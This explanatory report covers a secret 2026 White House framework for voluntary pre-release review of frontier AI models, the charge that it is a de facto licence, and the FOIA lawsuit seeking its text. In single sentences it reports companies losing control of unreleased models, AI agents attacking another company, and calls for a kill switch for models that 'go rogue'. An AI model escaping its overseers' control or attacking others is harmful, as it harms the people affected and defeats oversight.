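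Secrecy leaves officials open to suspicions of cronyism. If they approve a model, people can suspect that its developer has political friends or that the evaluators ignored a serious flaw. If they restrict a model, as they did with Anthropic's in June, people can suspect a grudge. Londoño does not claim that either has happened, but even honest officials would have trouble answering these suspicions, because the evidence that could clear them is secret too.

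Londoño accepts that some details should stay classified because they would help someone plan a cyberattack. He wants the government to release the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. He goes further than the reporting when he writes that the framework will not mention which companies it covers or who the trusted partners are. Axios reported only that outsiders would not see the details, so the answers to some of his questions may well be in the framework.

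Other free-market groups had raised similar worries before August. In May the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warned that officials who vet models could extract political concessions, for example by asking a company why its model disagreed with federal policy. It preferred voluntary testing by CAISI. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews praised the June order for rejecting formal licensing but was uneasy about officials selecting trusted partners. In July the Cato Institute (2026) argued that an approval agency for AI would probably punish companies that were out of political favour. It thought the risk was especially high because AI models produce speech.

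The most specific examples come from Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which the center published in August, he imagined the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. He also imagined a president holding back one company's model while a competitor that the president's family had invested in released its own.

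Conner presents these cases as hypothetical. A party committee does not fit the order's stated purposes for early access very well. But Russian hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee's systems in 2016, so an official could give a respectable security reason for helping a political party. If the official then helped only one party, people outside the process might not find out.

Several real events also look suspicious, but each has another explanation.

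| What happened | Why it might be favouritism or punishment | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by order, while officials only made a request to OpenAI | Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration | Anthropic had already released its models and OpenAI had not, so a request was enough |
| The framework exempts open models | Nvidia's chief executive met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the briefing | Officials can download and test open models without the developer's help |
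| Officials settled lists of early users for Mythos and GPT-5.6 without publishing criteria | Places could have gone to political allies | Officials were improvising, and the Mythos list had more than 100 institutions, including government agencies |

The treatment of Anthropic is the most likely case of actual favouritism. Conner points out that the Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that can keep a supplier out of defence contracts. But he concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials lifted the controls after 18 days, let Anthropic comment on the draft and invited it to the briefing. This suggests they were not trying to shut the company out, although they may have changed their minds over the summer.

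The evidence about Nvidia is weaker. Mitchell reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick in the last week of July, when the framework was nearly final. The private lobbying that the New York Times described may have started earlier and had more effect. Even so, a company that gets a policy it argued for has not necessarily received a favour, particularly when there are practical reasons for the policy.

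The evidence that officials could show favouritism without detection is much stronger. The government has not published its criteria for trusted partners and does not have to report how reviews end, and companies have no known route of appeal. There may also be fewer people inside the government to object. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that CISA had lost a third of its workforce under Trump, along with almost all of its most experienced career managers. Having several departments involved provides some protection, since anyone arranging a favour might have to get it past officials who don't share the motive.

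In September, Hale (2026) covered the records lawsuit for TechRadar in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, under a headline claim that the administration "could be" hiding corruption. This claim concerns what the secrecy makes possible and adds no evidence that corruption occurred.

Publishing the outcomes of reviews would be of limited help in detecting favouritism, because there are so few frontier models. If officials reviewed six models and restricted two, and those were the only two made by a company the president dislikes, they would have restricted one of 15 possible pairs. A random choice would produce that result roughly 7% of the time. This would be suspicious but far from proof, and the two models might really have been the most dangerous.

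A better test would compare models that officials treated differently despite similar scores, and applicants for early access who got different answers despite similar qualifications. An inspector general with a security clearance could do this without publishing the benchmark. Officials' messages from the time would also be useful because they might contain reasons for a decision that are missing from the formal record.

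### A voluntary review that works like a licence

The framework is not formally a licensing system, because developers can decline the review and the June order creates no penalty for releasing a model that officials consider dangerous.

Critics had begun to talk about licensing well before officials finished the framework. On 26 June, the day OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Three days later, Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that people had been wondering whether officials were singling out Anthropic or making policy for the whole industry. He concluded from the news about OpenAI that the policy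 applied to the whole industry.

These writers were responding to officials' actions in June, so the framework's text could only partly confirm or refute their objections. Axios had similarly described a "shadow AI policy" in which the administration intervened case by case without stating any rules.

In August, people who rarely agree about regulation made the argument again. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended what the institute's *The high price of regulating AI* calls "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat. Thierer told Semafor that Trump's team was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. In his brief comment, he did not explain how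 the licensing would work.

Londoño, a libertarian, starts from a position close to Thierer's. He called the framework "allegedly voluntary" and warned that it could become as prescriptive as a licensing regime. Unlike the others, he also pointed out that it is unclear whether a developer remains liable for damage if it makes a false claim about safety and the government still clears the model. A company might want the review because it hopes to avoid liability, which would make the review resemble a licence even without any threat. But the order does not protect reviewed models from lawsuits, so a developer that relied on the government's clearance would be taking a risk.

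Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, is a fierce critic of Trump and the investors who backed him. He wrote more about which companies would get to protect their businesses with regulation than about licensing. He criticised Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had supported Trump in the name of small technology companies, or "little tech". Masnick thought the new framework was much worse for such companies than anything Biden had proposed. He suspected that officials were hiding either their own incompetence or the names of the people they had allowed to write the rules, but he offered no direct evidence for either.

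Masnick also called the framework almost exactly the same plan as Biden's, which is only partly right. Biden's 2023 order was compulsory but required less. Developers of the largest models had to report their safety test results to the government, but did not have to hand over a model before release. The voluntary testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, under Biden, are a closer precedent.

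Conner comes from the centre-left and, unlike Thierer, does not object to the government having power over AI models. He wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. He objects that Trump took such a power without a law. In his August article, he argues that the steps taken together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. He still described the system as licensing in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare. There he asked, among other things, which models the framework covers, who can see it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

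### Why a company might feel unable to refuse

The order lets a developer skip the review, even for a model that is very good at hacking, but the government's dealings with AI companies could discourage it from doing so. In June, Lutnick gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply with a separate order. His export-control chief later told Congress that the department had tools to use on companies that left the review pathway. OpenAI accepted a request to limit GPT-5.6 and waited for what it called a green light.

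The developer may also sell to the government. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the law firm Fenwick described the review as voluntary and then noted that the federal government is a significant customer for many of these companies. A developer could worry about losing a contract even if officials never threatened it. According to Campus Technology, the administration had not publicly confirmed any conditions on federal funding or purchases, so companies may only be inferring this pressure.

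Those calculations do not obviously favour the review. Suppose the developer sees a one in four chance that refusing will lead to an order like Anthropic's. If the order lasted 18 days, the expected loss would be 4.5 days, much less than a 30-day review. The review would be the better choice only if an order did at least as much damage as 120 days of delay. A cautious company might well expect that, since an order can cut off paying customers without warning and for an unknown length of time. The review may also delay the launch by less than 30 days if the company uses the time to prepare.

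A developer that gives in to a request has no order to challenge in court, and refusing gives it one only if officials then issue an order. The Supreme Court considered this problem in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which a New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association. The Court asked whether someone could reasonably understand the regulator's conduct as a threat of government punishment. Lower courts have looked at the official's wording and powers, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the recipient took the message as a threat.

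That was a free speech case, and a court might not apply it to the release of an AI model, but the questions are useful here. The Commerce Department clearly had the power to restrict a model, and its export-control chief had mentioned using that power. OpenAI behaved as though refusing would be risky. But the officials' exact wording to the company is unknown, and a White House official denied in July that OpenAI needed permission. The events of June and July fit Conner's description fairly well. It is much less clear that the framework has worked this way since August, because there is no report of officials using it to stop or delay a release.

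### The case against calling it a licence

The strongest evidence against these objections is the order's own disclaimer. It covers only section 3 of the order, so the Federation of American Scientists and Fenwick are too generous in reading it as an outright ban on mandatory licensing. A company could still quote the disclaimer to an official who claimed that the order required a review.

The framework's narrow scope also limits the harm. Open models are exempt and developers of less advanced systems have nothing to submit, so the licence, if it is one, probably applies to only a few companies and burdens the industry less than Thierer's comment might suggest. But many other businesses build products on those companies' models, and a restriction would affect them too, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

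Some critics had nearly the opposite complaint, that the rules were too weak. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology, Forlini reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Both sides could be right, since officials might be able to pressure a company they were determined to stop and still have no reliable way to make the others take part.

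A refusal would be the clearest test of whether the scheme is voluntary. If a developer declined the review, released a covered model and suffered no consequences, the scheme would look voluntary, at least for that company. If an export-control letter or a cancelled contract followed, Conner's case would be much stronger. Full participation would prove little either way, because companies have their own reasons to take part, such as getting flaws fixed before a launch, and OpenAI reportedly supported the order before Trump signed it. Researchers would then need the messages between officials and companies, and the framework's instructions for handling refusals.

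## September to December 2026: pressure from campaigners and Congress

People at Americans for Responsible Innovation, the R Street Institute and the Center for American Progress criticised the White House's approach in August. On 9 September 2026, the three groups and 25 others wrote to President Trump, asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. A week earlier, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had announced a lawsuit to obtain the text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

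*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) named two conservative-leaning signatories of the letter, R Street and Americans for Prosperity. The others included the National Association of Voice Actors, but most were consumer, civil liberties or progressive groups, such as Public Citizen and Common Cause, so the coalition leaned left. However, R Street and Americans for Prosperity generally want less regulation, so the White House could not easily dismiss the letter as a demand for more of it.

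Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) said the government had "an unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". The groups accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold "some portions" for confidentiality or national security, but did not say which. "Standards" could include the threshold for a covered model, which officials set through a classified process. The White House could have met most of the request by publishing a redacted copy.

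Like other critics, the groups also argued that the secrecy would erode public trust and help the largest AI companies. Their more original argument was that Congress, which was drafting its own rules for advanced AI, could unknowingly write rules that conflicted with the framework. For example, if a law began a 30-day review when a developer handed over its model, but the framework began the review at a different point, developers could face two conflicting timetables.

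The letter is less accurate about the government's powers. The groups wrote that the framework gave officials the power to deny or restrict public access to a model, but the June order gives them no such power. Officials relied on export-control law instead when they took Anthropic's models offline. Rocco's press release, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, called the framework the only federal check on models before deployment, although the Commerce Department was already testing some models under separate voluntary agreements.

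The groups sent copies to Howard Lutnick, Sean Cairncross, Michael Kratsios and the party leaders in both houses of Congress, but not to the heads of the three departments that the order had put in charge of the framework. They probably judged that Cairncross's office, ONCD, mattered more, since it had briefed the companies.

Bot Mutiny reported that ONCD was still withholding the framework on 30 October. Whether or not the White House had replied to the groups, it had not done what they asked.

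### What the campaigners agreed on

On the day the decision became public, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had argued that rules cannot restrain AI companies unless outsiders know them too, according to Rocco's statement, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. Carson compared AI companies to banks, whose outside auditors need to know how the government defines a violation.

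The comparison with bank supervision is a good one, partly because American regulators publish their rules and examiners' manuals but keep each bank's ratings confidential. A similar arrangement for AI would let the public read the review procedure without seeing how a particular model scored.

The coalition agreed on publication but not on how much the government should regulate. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and another group of organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted transparent evaluations, and complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Public Citizen and Common Cause signed this letter too, but Americans for Prosperity did not.

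### The Democrats' letters

Five Democratic senators had written to the administration on 3 August, a day before the secrecy decision became public. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked nine questions and wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Gillibrand's office, lists the questions.

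In a question that went further than most critics did later, the senators asked about changes that officials had told a developer to make to a model, formally or informally, especially under the threat of export controls. They also asked what legal authority officials had for such demands and how they recorded them. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that the company made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after talking to the government. If officials asked for those changes only by phone, there may be no document to request.

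The senators also argued that unpredictable rules helped China, because customers who thought Washington might suddenly cut off an American model could switch to a Chinese one. As evidence, they wrote that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June order against Anthropic. The rise is suggestive, but it may have had other causes, and it doesn't show how many customers switched.

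The five senators asked officials to explain their policy and to work with Congress on a public framework set in law. They did not ask for the text of the administration's own framework, and at that point they had no reason to think it would stay secret.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to the secrecy itself that week. According to Nolan, she wanted a civilian agency to govern AI so that people could see and question its work, and did not want the job "buried inside the national security apparatus".

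On 28 September, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the Treasury, asking it to explain the secret, voluntary tests and to say why the government had not announced a federal investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. On 5 October they wrote to Scott Bessent, Lutnick and other officials about the industry's influence on the framework. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported the second letter, and *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* (Li Dan, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, described its contents in detail.

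Citing press reports, the two senators wrote that ONCD had first proposed a much stricter plan than the draft that leaked in May. The original plan would have required a 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days in which only a limited group could use the model. The government could have blocked a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The order that Trump signed in June provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days and gives the government no power to block a release.

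Warren and Blumenthal blamed lobbying for the change. In their account, the plan became voluntary and narrower after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. The review then shrank from 90 days to 30 after Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk reportedly raised concerns with Trump. The timing is consistent with this, since Trump spoke to both men shortly before he cancelled the May signing. But officials could also have decided for themselves that 135 days was too long, especially since they would have needed enough staff to test every new model.

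The senators set a deadline of 19 October and asked for records that could help settle the question:

- drafts of the executive order, and records of meetings and messages about it between companies and officials
- a 31-item questionnaire that ONCD had reportedly sent to the industry, with the companies' answers
- the risks and capabilities that the government tests for, its benchmarks, and what it does when a model fails
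- whether officials had consulted independent evaluators, consumer groups, infrastructure operators or academics

The questionnaire might be the most useful item. If ONCD sent it before drafting the rules, comparing the answers with the final text would show which companies got what they wanted.

Any answer the senators received did not lead the government to publish the framework, which ONCD was still withholding eleven days after their deadline.

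### Republican positions

Republicans took several positions on AI that autumn, but few concerned the framework's secrecy. Ted Budd had written to the White House in June asking it to let CAISI publish its evaluations, and two House Republicans had joined Democrats in a letter asking for the evidence against Anthropic's models. Both letters came before the decision to withhold the framework.

Senator Bernie Moreno put pressure on Anthropic instead of the administration. On 5 October he wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning against alarmism. Li reported that Moreno saw a contradiction in inviting Americans to invest in the company while telling them its technology might wipe out humanity. Moreno accepted that frontier AI carried risks but did not think they justified pausing development.

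Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). That is a much stronger power than anything in the June order. Congress could create it without publishing the framework, so supporting tougher rules did not necessarily mean supporting publication.

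### Bills in Congress

Trahan's alternative was the FRONTIER Act, which she sponsored with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework.

Civilian control would probably make the rules easier for the public to see. A civilian agency that writes binding rules normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and publish the final version, but the law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from that procedure. Congressional committees also tend to question civilian agencies in open hearings, while the intelligence committees do much of their work in closed session.

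But civilian control would not guarantee openness. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI, a civilian body, to stop publishing its evaluations. A law would need to list what the agency must publish and by when. If Congress also wanted the existing framework, it would have to ask for it separately, since a new system could replace it without anyone releasing the text.

Senate leaders were also working on a bill. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described private negotiations in September between the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Klobuchar promised "commonsense guardrails". On the day of the coalition letter, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements. At the time, OpenAI was taking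 part in the voluntary scheme, whose framework was secret.

*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), published by ABC News on 15 September, reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. By 9 October, the Thune and Klobuchar bill still appeared far from a deal, Hashim and Irwin wrote. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through that bill or the FRONTIER Act in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

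### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton was already connected to the framework because he coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models the framework covers. The task force could have taken over the framework, but there is no good evidence that it did.

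The records lawsuit provides the best evidence about who controls the text. At the end of October ONCD, not Clayton's office, claimed the exemptions for the framework, which shows that the new task force had not reversed the decision on publication by then. The claim is weaker evidence about who was running the reviews, because ONCD would have had to account for its own records from the summer even if another office had since taken over the work.

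Clayton's appointment could make publication more or less likely. As an intelligence chief, he may be inclined to keep more of the process secret. But he would know how to publish part of a sensitive document, because his office already publishes yearly surveillance figures and he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes listed companies disclose their finances.

### After the midterm elections

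Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Until then, the Democrats who wrote to the administration are in the minority and cannot force officials to answer.

The change matters because agencies cannot use FOIA's exemptions to withhold information from Congress. The Justice Department applies this rule only to committees and their chairs, and treats a request from an individual member much like one from the public. A chair who asks for the framework will therefore be in a stronger position than Warren or Gillibrand was in 2026.

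Some of the letter writers may soon chair committees. If Democrats keep their current order of seniority, Warren will lead the Senate Banking Committee, whose responsibilities include export controls. Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which can subpoena agencies and companies. Warner holds the same position on the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA.

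In a letter of 19 November about the contest for majority leader, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. With 56 seats, they would still need Republican votes for some actions. The letter proposes a Select Committee on AI and support for independent evaluators, but does not mention the framework (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

| Route to the text | Votes | The president's options | Who would see it |
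|---|---|---|---|
| Committee subpoena | A committee majority, or the chair alone under some committees' rules | Refuse and claim executive privilege | The committee first |
| Senate release of classified material | A Senate majority, once the Intelligence Committee has the text | Object, but not veto | The public |
| Disclosure law | A House majority and usually 60 senators, so at least four Republicans | Veto | The public |
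| Disclosure law over a veto | Two-thirds of each house, so at least 11 Republican senators if all vote | None, except to challenge the law in court | The public |

The Senate's power to release classified material comes from a resolution it passed in 1976. That power is the only route in the table that could make the text public without the president's agreement or a two-thirds vote. But senators have been very reluctant to overrule a president this way, and some who want the framework published would probably still refuse.

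A subpoena is the most likely first step, but it could take years. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, and he did not testify until June 2021, after the administration had changed. With a similar delay, a dispute that began in January 2027 would outlast Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Officials might offer to let a few members of Congress read the framework in a secure room. This would help Congress write its own law, but companies outside the August briefing would still not know the rules.

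Committees could turn to the AI companies instead. The companies could not copy the final text, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google presumably still have the July draft and their edits, and a committee could question the employees who attended the briefing. Companies cannot claim executive privilege, but the White House could still try to stop them from cooperating, as the Justice Department did in 1976 when it sued to prevent AT&T from giving a House subcommittee letters about national security wiretaps. The appeals court declined to rule for either side and told the two branches to negotiate.

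## The records lawsuit, August to December 2026

A request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) creates a duty that a court can enforce, unlike the letters from campaigners and senators, which the White House could ignore. The requester does not have to give a reason, and the agency normally has 20 working days to decide what it will release. The law has nine exemptions, but if only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest wherever it can reasonably separate the two.

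A requester who gets a refusal or no answer can sue. The judge then considers the matter afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and requires the agency to justify withholding the records, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in a case filed in 2022. The requester can't argue about records it hasn't seen, so the agency usually supplies a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and names the exemption claimed for it.

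### Which White House offices FOIA covers

FOIA applies to agencies, and only some White House offices count as agencies. In 1980 the Supreme Court excluded the president's immediate personal staff and any unit whose sole function is to advise and assist the president, which is why FOIA does not cover the National Security Council. An appeals court held in 1971 that FOIA did cover the forerunner of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), because that office evaluated federal research programmes as well as advising the president.

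ONCD, the White House cyber office, accepts that FOIA covers it. In March 2026 it proposed its first FOIA regulations, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), and committed itself to "the fullest possible disclosure of records". America First Legal, a conservative group, had already sued ONCD's director under FOIA in February (*Complaint*, 2026).

But ONCD says on its *FOIA and Legal* page that it does not process requests for the White House Office, where the president's closest aides work. If one of those aides decided to withhold the framework and explained why in an email, FOIA would cover the email only if a copy went to an agency. Otherwise, the public could not request it under the Presidential Records Act until January 2034 at the earliest, five years after Trump's term ends.

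### Samuel Hammond's argument

Samuel Hammond, AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, filed a FOIA request for the framework within about a day of the August briefing. He told Mitchell that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order "do not have executive privilege" and that final agency decisions "are textbook public records".

He is right that finality matters. FOIA lets agencies withhold the frank discussions that come before a decision, but in 1975 the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover the rules an agency applies. Otherwise agencies could govern by secret law. FOIA also requires agencies to publish some of these rules, such as policy statements they have adopted, even if no one requests them.

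The point about executive privilege is weaker. Under FOIA, an agency can withhold a record that would reveal confidential communications with the president or close presidential advisers, and courts have applied this protection to final documents as well as drafts. A document can also be classified whether or not it is final. Hammond's argument therefore addresses only part of one of the three exemptions that ONCD later claimed for the framework.

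### The requests of 7 August

Two days after Mitchell's article, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The group asked for the framework's complete text, its legal authority, and the names of the companies that took part or that officials had considered. It also asked for the terms, legal authority and company names for GOLD EAGLE.

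The White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July and said the scheme was already taking in flaws and deciding which were most urgent. The announcement did not name any participating company or describe the terms. The clearinghouse is separate from the framework, but AI companies take part in both under rules that outsiders can't read.

Protect Democracy also asked the agencies to put its requests ahead of others. FOIA allows this for groups that mainly spread information, if the public urgently needs to know about something the government is doing. Agencies have ten days to decide.

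None of the four agencies agreed. In *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), the group's lawyer swore that ONCD had replied on the tenth day, saying it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources to search, locate, and review the records". She treated this as a refusal and appealed the next day. The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not reply. OSTP answered that it could not accept requests sent as email attachments, so she pasted the text into a new message on 25 August.

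The claim of limited resources may be partly true. OSTP's *FY26 Chief FOIA Officers Report* (2026) lists two full-time FOIA staff. But the main document was easy to find, since ONCD had hosted a meeting about it three days before the request arrived.

### The suit of 1 September

Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of failing to speed up the requests and produce records. The ordinary deadline for most of the requests was three days away, so the suit depended at first on the claim that the matter was urgent.

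The lawsuit names the Treasury as a defendant but not the NSA or CISA, the other two agencies that the executive order put in charge of the framework. Leaving out the NSA may have been sensible, because a 1959 law lets it withhold almost any information about its activities.

The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order a judge can make before deciding the whole case. It wanted the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to release all non-exempt records by 30 September, along with a Vaughn index for the rest. To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm a later victory could not repair. The judge also considers the effect on other people and the public interest.

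In its memorandum to the court, Protect Democracy gave three reasons for urgency, one of which was a deadline in Congress. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, was due to expire on 30 September. GOLD EAGLE relies on the act, and a senior official had said that without a renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The group argued that Congress should know how GOLD EAGLE worked before voting. That is a good reason to release the terms of GOLD EAGLE quickly, but it has little to do with the framework. The deadline was also likely to move, since the Senate had already voted to extend the act to 11 December and the group expected the House to agree.

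The group also argued that developers release new models every few weeks, so the public would learn the rules only after officials had applied them several more times. This is the best argument for releasing the framework itself, but it involves no fixed deadline. Judges who have ordered fast releases have often done so before a set event, such as an election or the end of a census. One exception came in 2017, when a judge ordered faster processing of Protect Democracy's request for the legal basis of military action against Syria.

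Finally, the group submitted statements from people who said they had to make decisions without knowing the rules. Josh Becker, a California state senator, wrote that his legislature was considering AI standards and "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". Griff Bohm, an investor, wrote that it is possible to price a burdensome rule but not an unknowable one. Arthur Rothrock called each choice of a model "a bet placed blind". His company, Legion LegalTech, had lost access to Anthropic's models in June.

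Becker's statement may have come too late to help. He wrote that the bills would face final votes before the session ended. Protect Democracy filed his statement on 1 September, but California's constitution bars the legislature from passing most bills after 31 August in an election year. The businesses' statements don't depend on a date, but a judge could reply that companies routinely make decisions under uncertain rules.

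Protect Democracy was far from certain to win the injunction. In April, a judge in the same court had refused one to a group seeking the training documents for officials who redacted the Epstein files, FOIA Advisor reported. Protect Democracy's proposed order also covered only non-exempt records, so even if the judge had signed it in full, the agencies could have complied by producing an index and withholding the framework.

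### The 132 pages and the narrowed request

By 15 September, two weeks after the suit, OSTP had produced its 132 pages. Little in them was legible beyond the names of Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein. Marcus, who received the pages from Protect Democracy, was astonished that the government had responded so quickly. The group's lawyer told him she expected to agree on a schedule for further releases very soon.

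That day the two sides filed a joint report in which the group narrowed its request, according to Bot Mutiny. It now asked for four things:

- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that set out the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE
- the documents that identify the trusted partners
- records that identify the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

The group dropped its broader request for the names of every company that took part in either scheme or that officials had considered. It could expect a quicker answer because the agencies would have far fewer records to search, but the next release would include less about which companies officials had invited and which they had passed over.

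### The letter of 30 October

ONCD replied for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all, telling the group that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The Information, which saw the letter, reported that the administration had refused "despite an agreement struck in September". If the agreement only set a schedule, as the lawyer's comment to Marcus suggests, the refusal did not necessarily break it, because an agency can meet a deadline by explaining why it won't release anything.

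Protect Democracy posted the letter and the index on its website. Bot Mutiny's account of the index gives these details:

| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 records, all emails except for one Commerce Department letter, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model early | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

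The index is the best evidence so far that the framework exists as a finished document. The framework is dated one day before the deadline, which fits the White House official's statement that the agencies completed it on time. At seven pages, the framework is probably too short for much technical detail about how officials test a model, but it could easily cover the subjects that leaked in August, such as storage, access and the exemption for open models.

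The leaks left it unclear in September whether officials had started using the framework or were still preparing to. The emails settle this, because the last is dated 17 September, so officials were still approving early users more than six weeks after they finished the text. The first email is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department letter may well be the one that Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic on 26 June with a list of approved organisations, though the index does not identify it.

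In explaining why it withheld the emails, ONCD wrote that the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to it. This supports OpenAI's account of the process in June, in which the company supplied names and the government gave feedback. It also suggests that an organisation has little chance of becoming a trusted partner unless it is already a customer of the developer.

The index does not describe any record as the terms of GOLD EAGLE. Officials may never have given companies written terms, or the agencies may have missed them in the search. Protect Democracy could challenge the search in court, where the agencies would have to explain which files they searched and what words they used.

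The government also has records beyond the 60 pages. OSTP alone had produced 132 pages in September under the broader request, and an exchange between two officials about the framework might not fall into any of the four narrower categories.

### What the government has to prove

The government claims four exemptions, each with its own test.

| Exemption | What it protects | What the government must show |
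|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified national security information | An authorised official classified it under the president's rules, and its release could be expected to cause damage that the official can identify or describe |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps secret | The other law requires secrecy or sets criteria for it, and covers this information |
| 4 | Confidential business information | It is commercial, came from outside the government, and its owner normally keeps it private |
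| 5 | Internal government communications that a court would treat as privileged | The record stayed within the government and a recognised privilege covers it |

Since 2016, agencies withholding a record have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from releasing it, unless a law forbids the release. This requirement matters most under Exemption 5, where an agency can no longer withhold an old draft just because it is a draft.

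The claim under Exemption 4 is fairly strong. Companies usually keep customer lists private, and a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest criminals as well as competitors. The claim is weaker if officials added or removed names, because the government made those decisions. Some of the security risk may also have passed, because GPT-5.6 has been on general release since July and a hacker gains little from knowing who had it in June.

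Exemption 3 looks like the weakest claim, at least for the framework. ONCD cites the same 2015 act that supports GOLD EAGLE. The act requires agencies to keep secret any "cyber threat indicator" or "defensive measure" shared with the government under it. A threat indicator is information such as a description of a software flaw, and a defensive measure is something applied to a computer system to stop an attack. A procedure that officials wrote for reviewing AI models doesn't obviously fit either definition.

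The government's best reply is that parts of the framework describe how to protect a model from theft, and that companies supplied some of those parts when they edited the July draft. That might justify withholding a paragraph on secure storage, but it would not justify withholding one that says when the 30 days begin. The government could still try to invoke the NSA's 1959 secrecy law, which would be a stronger basis for withholding anything about that agency's role. But the appeals court in Washington generally expects agencies to raise all their exemptions together, before the trial judge rules.

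### Whether the framework is classified

In August a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, and The Next Web reported this as fact. Protect Democracy relied on it in its complaint, writing that it "does not seek classified information". But ONCD now claims Exemption 1, which covers classified information, and wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

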